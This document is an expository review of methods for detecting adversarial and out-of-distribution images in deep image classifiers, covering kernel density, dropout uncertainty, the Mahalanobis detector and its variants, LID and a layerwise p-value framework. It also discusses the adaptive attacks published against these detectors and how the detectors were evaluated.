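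In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied PCA to hidden layers. The late components of one layer separated clean from adversarial images with over 99% accuracy. They rejected this as a detector because late components hardly affect the label, so an informed attacker could remove the signal without weakening the attack. Instead, they computed statistics of each layer's output, such as extreme values and percentiles, and passed them to a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer. On ImageNet photographs, the chain was about 91% accurate for one network and 83% for another. Because the statistics aren't differentiable, Li and Li expected them to resist gradient-based attacks.

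Carlini and Wagner didn't need an adaptive attack against Li and Li's chain of classifiers. The first classifier caught 62% of their adversarial examples on MNIST at a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at a 40% rate. They report false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain, but these figures are doubtful. They describe a chain that rejects an image if any classifier flags it, so false alarms accumulate. Li and Li's chain accepts an image as soon as one classifier confidently labels it clean, so false alarms should become rarer at each stage. Some of Li and Li's layers were also weak when used alone. This makes the result the least conclusive of the ten.

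### Distance from the training data in feature space

Carlini and Wagner tested two defences based on the data distribution, the kernel two-sample test and kernel density detection. The two-sample test failed against attacks that had not been adapted to it. Kernel density detection comes closest to the idea that adversarial examples are OOD because they lie in low-density regions.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and looked for them in the features of the last hidden layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be these features and $X_t$ the training images of the class $t$ that the classifier assigns to $x$. The score is the average similarity

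$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the detector rejects images that score too low. If an attack turns a cat into a "dog", the detector compares its features with those of real dogs, and Feinman and colleagues expected them to be unusually far away.

Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than the clean images they came from. By this measure, most attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their true class, so no threshold on the score can work well.

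Feinman and colleagues had also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and had found a lower density for 92.4% of their CIFAR-10 images. But their version of the attack changes as few pixels as possible, and it moved images by an average L2 distance of 2.70, about 16 times as far as the attack in the later study. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because their FGSM images had moved just as far and only 70.1% of them had a lower density. The two studies also used different networks.

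In hindsight, a high score isn't surprising. The logits are a linear function of these features, so raising the logit for "dog" tends to move the features towards those of real dogs. On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues saw the density for the wrong class rise as the attack proceeded, but they expected the image to stop short of the region that real members of the class occupy. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations* (2020) also reports that clean and adversarial images overlap in feature space, which makes distance a poor way to tell them apart.

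The detector did work on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it there by adding a penalty for being detected:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is their usual loss for fooling the classifier, and $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty falls to zero once the image scores higher than half the training set. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until it passed the detector. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people can begin to notice the changes. The attacker doesn't need the defender's data, since the attack worked equally well with a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images.

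### Dropout and a badly chosen loss

Feinman and colleagues' second detector tests whether a prediction is stable. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. They left it on after training, classified the same image many times, and measured how much the outputs varied. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$ out of $L$, the uncertainty is

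$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

This is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. If half the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, it is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Feinman and colleagues expected clean images to keep their label whichever units were missing, and the labels of adversarial images to change from run to run.

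This was the strongest of the ten defences. It caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then tried the method that had bypassed the detector networks, replacing $D(x)$ with $U(x)$ minus the detection threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples.

The attack had failed because of its loss function. The algorithm uses a single constant $c$ to weigh the loss against the size of the change to the image, which works only if the loss responds to the image at a roughly steady rate. The uncertainty depends on probabilities, and these barely move once the network is confident. With two classes, widening the gap between the logits from 3 to 4 raises the probability of the likelier class by 2.9 percentage points. Widening the gap from 10 to 11 raises that probability by 0.003 points, about a thousand times less, so no value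 of $c$ suits both cases.

So they dropped the uncertainty from the loss. They took $K$ copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and minimised the sum of the usual logit-based losses over all of them:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If every copy outputs the target class $t$, a new random copy will very probably do so too, and the uncertainty will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector. If they had stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have looked like a fairly secure defence. Gao and colleagues' joint attack on semantic-aware MMD may likewise be too weak to show whether that detector is secure.

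Feinman and colleagues had already reported signs of this weakness. The uncertainty rose for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images when they stopped an iterated attack as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when they let it run well past that point. The density score fell for 98.8% of the images under the longer attack, which is why they recommended using both scores together. Carlini and Wagner report attacks on each score separately but not on the combination.

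Dropout forced attackers to change images more. The average distance between an original image and its adversarial version rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to 1.1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 1.1 changes each colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner think the distance rose because the attack must work on networks the attacker hasn't seen, as it must when adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks. They call dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

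The last defence, also from Li and Li, replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it before classification. On ImageNet images that their detector had caught, this put the true class among the network's top five predictions 73.0% of the time, up from almost never. On MNIST, it corrected 80% of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary adversarial examples. But averaging is equivalent to another layer at the front of the network, so an attacker can include it when computing gradients. When the attack did this, the average distance between the original and adversarial images didn't increase.

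| Defence | Supposed sign of an attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "outlier" class | Learned pattern in the pixels | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Distance 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Learned pattern in the pixels | 98% caught on MNIST | Distance 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector on a hidden layer | Learned pattern in the features | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, 28% false positives | Distance 0.169 → 0.227 |
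| PCA of the image | Large late components | Signal on MNIST, none on CIFAR-10 | Evaded using early components only |
| Discarding late components | Attacks need late components | Not a detector | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers | Unusual layer statistics | First stage: 62% caught on MNIST, 37% false positives | Not reported |
| Kernel two-sample test | Different distribution | Missed on both datasets | Not reported |
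| Kernel density | Features far from the assigned class | Signal on MNIST, reversed on CIFAR-10 | Distance 2.05 → 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty | Unstable predictions | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distance 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST, about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Errors vanish after blurring | 80% corrected on MNIST | No increase in distance |

### Advice for testing detectors

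Carlini and Wagner make four recommendations to designers of detectors, and note that most of the seven papers followed none of them. Designers should test against a strong iterative attack, since most detectors that catch FGSM and JSMA fail against better attacks. They should then attack the detector themselves, using a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector. They should test on datasets besides MNIST, where several defences worked for reasons that didn't carry over to CIFAR-10. Finally, they should publish their code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten defences even on request.

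Results should include both the detection rate and the false positive rate, because accuracy alone can mislead. A detector with 60% accuracy might be useful if it never rejects a clean image, but useless if it rejects many. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, though even that false positive rate is high when attacks are rare.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known intrinsic property that distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images. The ten defences covered pixels, hidden features, densities and the stability of predictions, and attackers could usually control these by including them in the optimisation. Still, ten failures on two sets of small images don't prove that no such property exists. Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was the most promising direction, especially if someone could stop adversarial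 examples from transferring between networks. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) later bypassed a detector that measures how the logits respond to random noise.

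## The Mahalanobis detector for both kinds of unusual input

Most earlier detectors targeted either adversarial or novel images, and their designers rarely tested them on the other kind. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed one score for both. Like the kernel density detector, the score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but it also accounts for features varying much more in some directions than in others. It works with any trained classifier, without retraining. It uses the low-density sense of OOD, but with the density of the features instead of the pixels.

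### The distance and the assumption behind it

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$ in the layer before the logits. For each class $c$, the method averages the features of its $N_c$ training images:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

It then computes one covariance matrix for all classes together, which describes how far features usually stray from their class mean in each direction. With $N$ training images in total,

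$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

and the score is $M(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$, so only the nearest class counts. The detector rejects inputs that score too low.

Suppose there are two features, the class mean is at the origin, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, so clean inputs have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is quite normal, and the second is four.

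Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$. The log density of class $c$ at $x$ is then $-\tfrac12 d_c(x)$ plus a constant, and

$$-\tfrac12 d_c(x) = -\tfrac12\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute the class probabilities. The rest is linear in the features, like a logit. The class probabilities therefore have the same form as a softmax classifier's, and Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such distributions.

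This is only suggestive, because many other feature distributions give the same class probabilities. The term that cancels measures how unusual the features are overall, so a classifier can be very accurate without providing any information about it. Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by assigning each image to the class with the smallest $d_c$. On CIFAR-10, this got 94.1% accuracy with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, compared with 93.6% for the network's own softmax. So the means and covariance describe the differences between classes well, but the experiment doesn't test whether they describe the density.

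### Pre-processing and layer weights

The full detector adds two steps. The first changes each input slightly before scoring it, in the direction that raises its score:

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the detector, not the limit on an attacker's perturbation. The formula resembles FGSM, but the defender uses it to make every input look more normal. This helps detection if the scores of clean inputs improve more than those of unusual ones. Lee and colleagues took the idea from ODIN, an earlier OOD detector based on softmax confidence. ODIN divides the logits by a constant of up to 1,000 before applying the softmax and shifts the pixels to raise the confidence of the predicted class.

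The second step computes a separate score $M_\ell$ at the end of each block of layers, with its own means and covariance. To keep the covariance matrices small, it first averages each feature channel over the whole image. The final score is a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. Lee and colleagues chose the weights $\alpha_\ell$ using logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples of both clean inputs and inputs of the kind to be detected.

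Pre-processing and using all layers account for much of the detector's success. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, the detector rejected 54.5% of SVHN house numbers when it used only the distance from the last layer. Adding pre-processing alone raised this to 92.3%, using all layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. ODIN, an earlier detector, rejected 86.6%.

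### Results on novel and adversarial images

The largest improvements over ODIN came on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. On a ResNet, with both detectors set to accept 95% of clean images, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 90.9% of images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, while ODIN rejected 45.6%. Lee and colleagues shrank the LSUN photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. Early layers often separated these from clean images better than the last layer did, so part of the signal may come from the resizing rather than from what the images show.

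The adversarial images came from FGSM, its iterated version, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The detectors were trained on clean, noisy and attacked versions of 10% of the test images. Noisy images counted as normal, which encouraged the logistic regression to ignore random noise and rely on other effects of an attack. This design is better than one that rejects any disturbed image. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

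| Detector | Fitted on | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and softmax confidence | Same attack | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Same attack | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | FGSM | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
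| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner images the detector rejects, but the results table and its discussion give it as an AUROC.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality and its bypass

The closest rival in these tests was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to characterize adversarial examples. It estimates the number of dimensions in which the data spread out around an input. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so when $d$ is large, most of an input's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest of them. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

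$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Lee and colleagues' appendix leaves out the inverse, without which the value would fall as the dimension rises.

For example, if the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 2, 2.8, 3.5 and 4, it is about 3.4. An image an attacker has pushed off the data manifold can differ from its neighbours in many more directions than a clean image can, so we would expect its estimate to be higher. The detector computes LID at many layers, finding neighbours within small batches of images, and combines the results by logistic regression. Lee and colleagues adopted the same way of combining layers.

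*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports an attack that cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with LID in place, at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The paper notes that Ma and colleagues hadn't proposed LID as a defence as such. It also lists LID among seven methods that obstruct an attacker's gradients without making the network much harder to fool. The obstacle may be the list of nearest neighbours, which changes abruptly as the attacker alters the image. The Mahalanobis detector did better than LID, but the comparison used fixed attacks, and better attacks had already defeated LID.

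### Is it one detector or several?

Lee and colleagues used the same score for novel and adversarial inputs, but they refitted the layer weights and the size of the pre-processing step for each kind. For the main OOD results, they fitted these settings on 1,000 images from the same collection they later tested on. Detection is much easier for a defender who already has 1,000 examples of the novel inputs to expect.

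Lee and colleagues recognized this and repeated the tests with weights fitted only to clean and FGSM images, without any OOD examples. The table gives the share of OOD images the detector rejected, again while accepting 95% of clean images.

| ResNet trained on | OOD images | Fitted on the same OOD collection | Fitted on FGSM | ODIN, fitted on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 40.3% |
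| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 94.1% | 79.8% |

The detector still beat ODIN in every row, but on CIFAR-100 it missed more than half of the house numbers and over two fifths of the scenes. The drop in detection also depends on the network. With a DenseNet, another common design, the CIFAR-100 detector still rejected 91.4% of LSUN images.

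The detector fitted on FGSM images also transferred unevenly to other attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUROC fell only from 95.8% to 93.9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but from 91.6% to 78.1% for DeepFool. The drop can be far larger for other detectors. The AUROC of a detector combining kernel density and softmax confidence fell from 82.3% to 16.2% on iterated FGSM, which means it usually ranked attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

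Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that detector weights fitted to one OOD collection can fail on another. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN was 98.2% with weights fitted on LSUN, but 43.4%, worse than guessing, with weights fitted on house numbers. Weights fitted on LSUN still gave 92.5% on house numbers. The defender would have to know in advance which examples to fit the weights on.

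A simpler version comes closer to detecting both kinds of input. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, computed the Mahalanobis distance using only clean CIFAR-10 images and set a single threshold that rejected 5% of clean images. The detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD images and 70% of house-number images. A threshold on softmax confidence caught 53% of the house-number images but none of the PGD images, because PGD had made the classifier misclassify them with high confidence. A single distance can therefore help detect both kinds of input, at least when nobody is trying to evade it.

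### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A softmax classifier compares features largely by their direction from the origin, so each class's features tend to spread outwards along their own ray. When they trained an MNIST classifier with only two features, the classes stretched in different directions, and no single covariance matrix fitted them all. Yet the detector worked well on ordinary networks with hundreds of features.

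To find out why, they split the distance into principal components. If $y_i$ is how far the features deviate from the class mean along component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it, then

$$d_c(x) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A component with little variance counts as much as one with a lot, as in the example with the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first nine of the ResNet's 512 components explained about 70% of the variance and were enough for a simple classifier to reach 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, accuracy was 20.5%. We'd expect this, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions.

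The pattern was reversed for detecting house numbers. Components 10 to 512 gave an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly above the 93.9% of the full distance, while the first nine gave 88.1%. The similar results for the full distance and the later components are partly expected, because each component adds about 1 to the average squared distance of clean training data, so the first nine make up less than 2% of it. The lower AUROC of the first nine is better evidence that the later components hold more of the useful information.

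They also tried ignoring the classes, by fitting one normal distribution to all the training features and measuring the distance from its mean. The AUROC on house numbers was again 93.9%. The version without classes also did about as well against most attacks. On Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 95.9% for their run of the original. There were exceptions, such as DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where dropping the classes lowered the AUROC from 85.3% to 73.5%.

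So the detector mostly uses information that the classifier ignores. This fits the algebra above, in which the term that measures overall unusualness cancels from the class probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore thought that ODIN, which uses softmax confidence, might add something new. Adding ODIN's score to the logistic regression often improved detection on OOD datasets that weren't used to fit it. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with the detector fitted on house numbers, it raised the AUROC on LSUN from 86.1% to 98.4%. But it made the detector worse at catching new adversarial attacks, since attackers manipulate confidence directly. A signal that helps detect novel images can thus make attacks harder to detect, which is a problem for anyone who wants one detector for both.

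### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

OOD detection research has since largely moved to computing the distance from the last layer only, though some later joint detectors still test every layer. Using one layer removes the need to fit layer weights, but the results depend heavily on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of the OOD images in a carefully cleaned collection for one network and 58.2% for the other.

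Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\|\phi(x)\|_2$. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all samples of a class should have about the same length. In the worse network, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were OOD, so the detector accepted them. Lengthening the features of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. Because only the length was changed, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

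The problem explains why the detector may accept a plain black square as a normal photograph. An image of one uniform colour activates the network only weakly and produces short feature vectors. The detector was also tested on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. For two of the three networks, it wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 to 14 of the tests.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

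$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Rescaling each feature vector to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. The class means, the covariance and the test scores all use the rescaled vectors. All three networks then passed all 17 tests on synthetic images. Averaged over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD collections, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The method gave slightly worse results for three networks, including two whose feature lengths were already close to those expected under a normal distribution.

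Ren and colleagues proposed an earlier revision, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes. In effect, it compares two densities, as Le Lan and Dinh recommend. On the same 44 networks, it wrongly accepted 41.8% of OOD images, barely fewer than the original. With rescaled features, it wrongly accepted 38.9%.

Even with the improvement, the detector wrongly accepts about a third of the OOD images. On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein's results also look much worse than the original ones. With a small ResNet, the ordinary distance wrongly accepted 79.5% of OOD images and the rescaled one 72.9%, whereas Lee and colleagues' fitted detector wrongly accepted only about 9% of LSUN images. The networks and OOD collections differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the fitted weights and pre-processing probably explain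 much of the gap. The main experiments on Mahalanobis++ cover OOD images but not adversarial ones, so they don't show whether rescaling helps with both.

### Attacks aimed at the distance

None of the four attacks in Lee and colleagues' main experiments was designed to evade the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) calculates that if the reported results held for all attacks, they would imply robustness well beyond that of the best classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi's analysis gives another reason for doubt, because Li and Li had rejected a similar signal on the grounds that an informed attacker could remove it.

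Lee and colleagues ran one test against an attacker who knew the detector's parameters. They searched for images that minimised the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, first using the last layer and then every block. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier gave them the chosen label. The detector still separated them from clean images better than competing detectors did. Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust to such attacks.

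That conclusion doesn't follow, because the search had no limit on how the image could look. Any clean photograph of the chosen class would normally pass the detector, so images that evade it exist, and the search failed to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists a success rate below 100% without such a limit as a sign of a weak attack. The search also left out the pre-processing step, which Lee and colleagues found very useful for catching these images.

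A better attack would add the Mahalanobis distance to the loss for fooling the classifier, as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) reports attacks that fooled LID up to 72% of the time and a detector called MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis score, up to 80% of the time. The paper attributes this to the scores being differentiable, which lets an attacker follow their gradients.

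Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, show more clearly how such an attack works. They trained an MNIST classifier to place each class around its own centre in feature space. They then used PGD to move digits towards the centre of a wrong class, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The features of the attacked digits ended up close to that centre. The attack used ordinary distance rather than Mahalanobis distance, which also counts small deviations in directions with little variance. An attacker can include those directions in the search too, because they are part of the same features.

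Borji tested this on CIFAR-10 with an unusual kind of attack. It changes an image so much that people can no longer recognize it, but the classifier still gives the original label with high confidence. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images until Borji added the distance to the quantity being minimised:

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, d(x')$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $y$ is the original label and $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance. With $\lambda = 0.001$, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and every image kept its label. The same images also evaded a second detector fitted to different data. Lee and colleagues had argued that knowing the detector's means and covariance is a demanding assumption, since computing them requires information about the training data. In this experiment, an attacker could do without them by fitting a substitute.

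The attack also worked against variants that used two layers or gave each class its own covariance. One of these had seemed to resist it, but only because its threshold and covariances came from the same data. That detector wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images.

Borji's attacker has an easier task than one who makes ordinary adversarial examples, because the changes can be very large and the features can stay near the image's own class instead of moving to another. So although the experiment shows that an attacker can use gradients to control the distance, it doesn't show how often changes too small to see could evade the complete detector, which uses every layer and the pre-processing step.

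The Mahalanobis distance remains a common baseline. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on medical images. It detected typical attacks well, but was less accurate and raised more false alarms than the paper's own method, which is based on adding noise. The paper describes the Mahalanobis detector as still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the features it uses.

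## Later joint detectors that test every layer

The Mahalanobis detector combines its layers using weights learned from examples of the attacks or novel images it should catch. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) replaced the learned weights with statistical tests that need only clean images. Its detector checks at every layer whether an image's nearest neighbours have the expected labels, converts each layer's result into a p-value, and combines the p-values into one score.

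### Counting neighbours at each layer

The defender first runs labelled clean images through the classifier and stores their features at each layer, from the raw pixels to the logits. These images must not come from the classifier's training set. Some layers have 65,536 features, so Raghuram and colleagues project all but the logits down to at most 590 dimensions, using a method that tries to keep neighbours close together.

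For a new image, the detector finds the $k$ most similar stored images at a given layer and counts how many belong to each class. Let $k_i$ be the count for class $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the share of neighbours from class $i$ that clean images with the same predicted label usually have at that layer. The test statistic is

$$T = \sum_i k_i \log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

This is 0 if the counts match the usual shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

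Suppose $k = 20$, and clean images that the classifier labels "cat" usually have 16 cats, 3 dogs and 1 truck among their neighbours at some layer. An attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the classifier outputs "cat", but its neighbours at this layer are still 6 cats, 13 dogs and 1 truck. Then $T = 6\log(6/16) + 13\log(13/3) + \log 1$, or about 13.2. The statistic also rises when more of the neighbours than usual are cats. An image with 20 cat neighbours gets 4.5, while one with 13 cats, 6 dogs and 1 truck gets 1.5.

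A $T$ of 4.5 may be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another, so the detector converts each $T$ into a p-value, the share of clean images with the same predicted label whose $T$ at that layer is at least as large. It also computes a p-value at each layer for every class the image might really belong to, using clean images of that class.

### Combining p-values when layers depend on each other

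Raghuram and colleagues mainly use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three independent tests whose p-values multiply to $P$, the combined p-value is

$$P\left(1 + L + \tfrac{1}{2}L^2\right), \qquad L = -\log P$$

If three layers give p-values of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20, then $P = 0.0012$, $L \approx 6.73$ and the combined p-value is about 0.036. At a threshold of 0.05, the combined test rejects the image, although no single layer's test would.

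This calculation assumes that the layers provide independent evidence. But each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so an image that looks odd at one layer will often look odd at the next. In the extreme case, three layers always give the same p-value. If that value is 0.10, Fisher's method combines the three values into 0.032, although the second and third layers add no information. In this case, a detector that rejected images with a combined p-value below 0.05 would reject 12% of clean images.

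The full method makes the p-values more dependent because it also tests every pair of layers, measuring how often clean images have statistics at least as large as the input's at both layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, 8 layers and 28 pairs give 36 p-values. If all 36 were identical, the false positive rate would be 28% instead of 5%.

Raghuram and colleagues avoid these false alarms by computing the final score for clean images and setting the threshold at the value that gives the false positive rate they want, instead of taking the combined p-value literally. Dependence between layers can still hurt detection, since a group of similar layers affects the score more than a single layer with different information.

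Raghuram and colleagues also tried two methods that handle dependence better. The harmonic mean of the p-values gives 0.10 for three copies of 0.10, as it should. The other method treats the statistics from all layers as one point and measures its distance from the points of clean images. Neither beat Fisher's method in most tests. On SVHN images attacked with PGD, the average precision was 73.8% with Fisher's method, 73.0% with the harmonic mean and 71.6% with the distance method. Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the attacks. They suspect that the distance method needs more clean images per class than they had. Leaving out the pairs of layers made almost no difference.

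### Separate scores for attacks and novel inputs

Raghuram and colleagues don't think an adversarial example has to be an outlier in the data as a whole. An altered dog that the classifier calls a cat should look unusual for a cat but fairly typical for a dog. If $q_c$ is the combined p-value for class $c$ and $\hat c$ is the predicted class, their score for attacks is

$$\log\frac{\max_{c \ne \hat c}\, q_c}{q_{\hat c}}$$

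If the altered dog has a p-value of 0.001 as a cat and 0.3 as a dog, its score is $\log 300 \approx 5.7$. A bicycle that the classifier calls a cat might have a p-value of 0.001 for every class, which would give a score of 0. For OOD inputs, the method therefore uses $-\log q_{\hat c}$ alone, which is 6.9 for both the dog and the bicycle.

So the framework has one set of tests but two scores, and a defender who doesn't know which kind of input to expect has to choose between them. Using the OOD score for everything seems to hurt detection only slightly. The table gives the average precision on adversarial images. PGD had a budget of only 1/255, which makes its images hard to detect.

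| Attacked images | Attack score, all layers | OOD score, all layers | Attack score, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 73.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 96.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 77.1% | 74.9% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 96.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% |

Testing every layer helped a lot on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it helped only slightly against PGD and not at all against the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack works on the logits, so the last layer may already contain most of the detectable evidence.

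The new detector had higher average precision than five others, including Mahalanobis and LID, in almost all tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On MNIST, some of the others did as well or better. It also helped that the new detector doesn't rely on known attacks. When Raghuram and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector on PGD images and tested it on Carlini–Wagner images, it did poorly, while their own detector ranked first on SVHN and second to a log-odds detector on CIFAR-10.

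The OOD tests used printed letters for an MNIST classifier, and house numbers and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The new detector beat two others that learn only from clean images, but it did worse than Mahalanobis, which was trained on examples of OOD images. Raghuram and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by training Mahalanobis on half of the OOD classes and testing on the other half. Both halves still came from the same dataset, so Mahalanobis could learn what its images have in common.

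### The adaptive attack and its budget

Raghuram and colleagues also designed an attack on their own detector. The attacker knows the classifier completely and the detector partly, without necessarily knowing its threshold or which layers it uses. Neighbour counts change in jumps, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so the attack replaces them with smooth counts. Every stored image contributes an amount between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the attacked image. If $\tilde k_c$ and $\tilde k_t$ are the smooth counts for the original class and the target class, added up over all layers, the attacker minimises

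$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\log\tilde k_c - \lambda\log\tilde k_t$$

On MNIST, this attack substantially weakened the version that uses Fisher's method as the changes grew larger. The distance method held up better, perhaps because the attack targeted the Fisher version.

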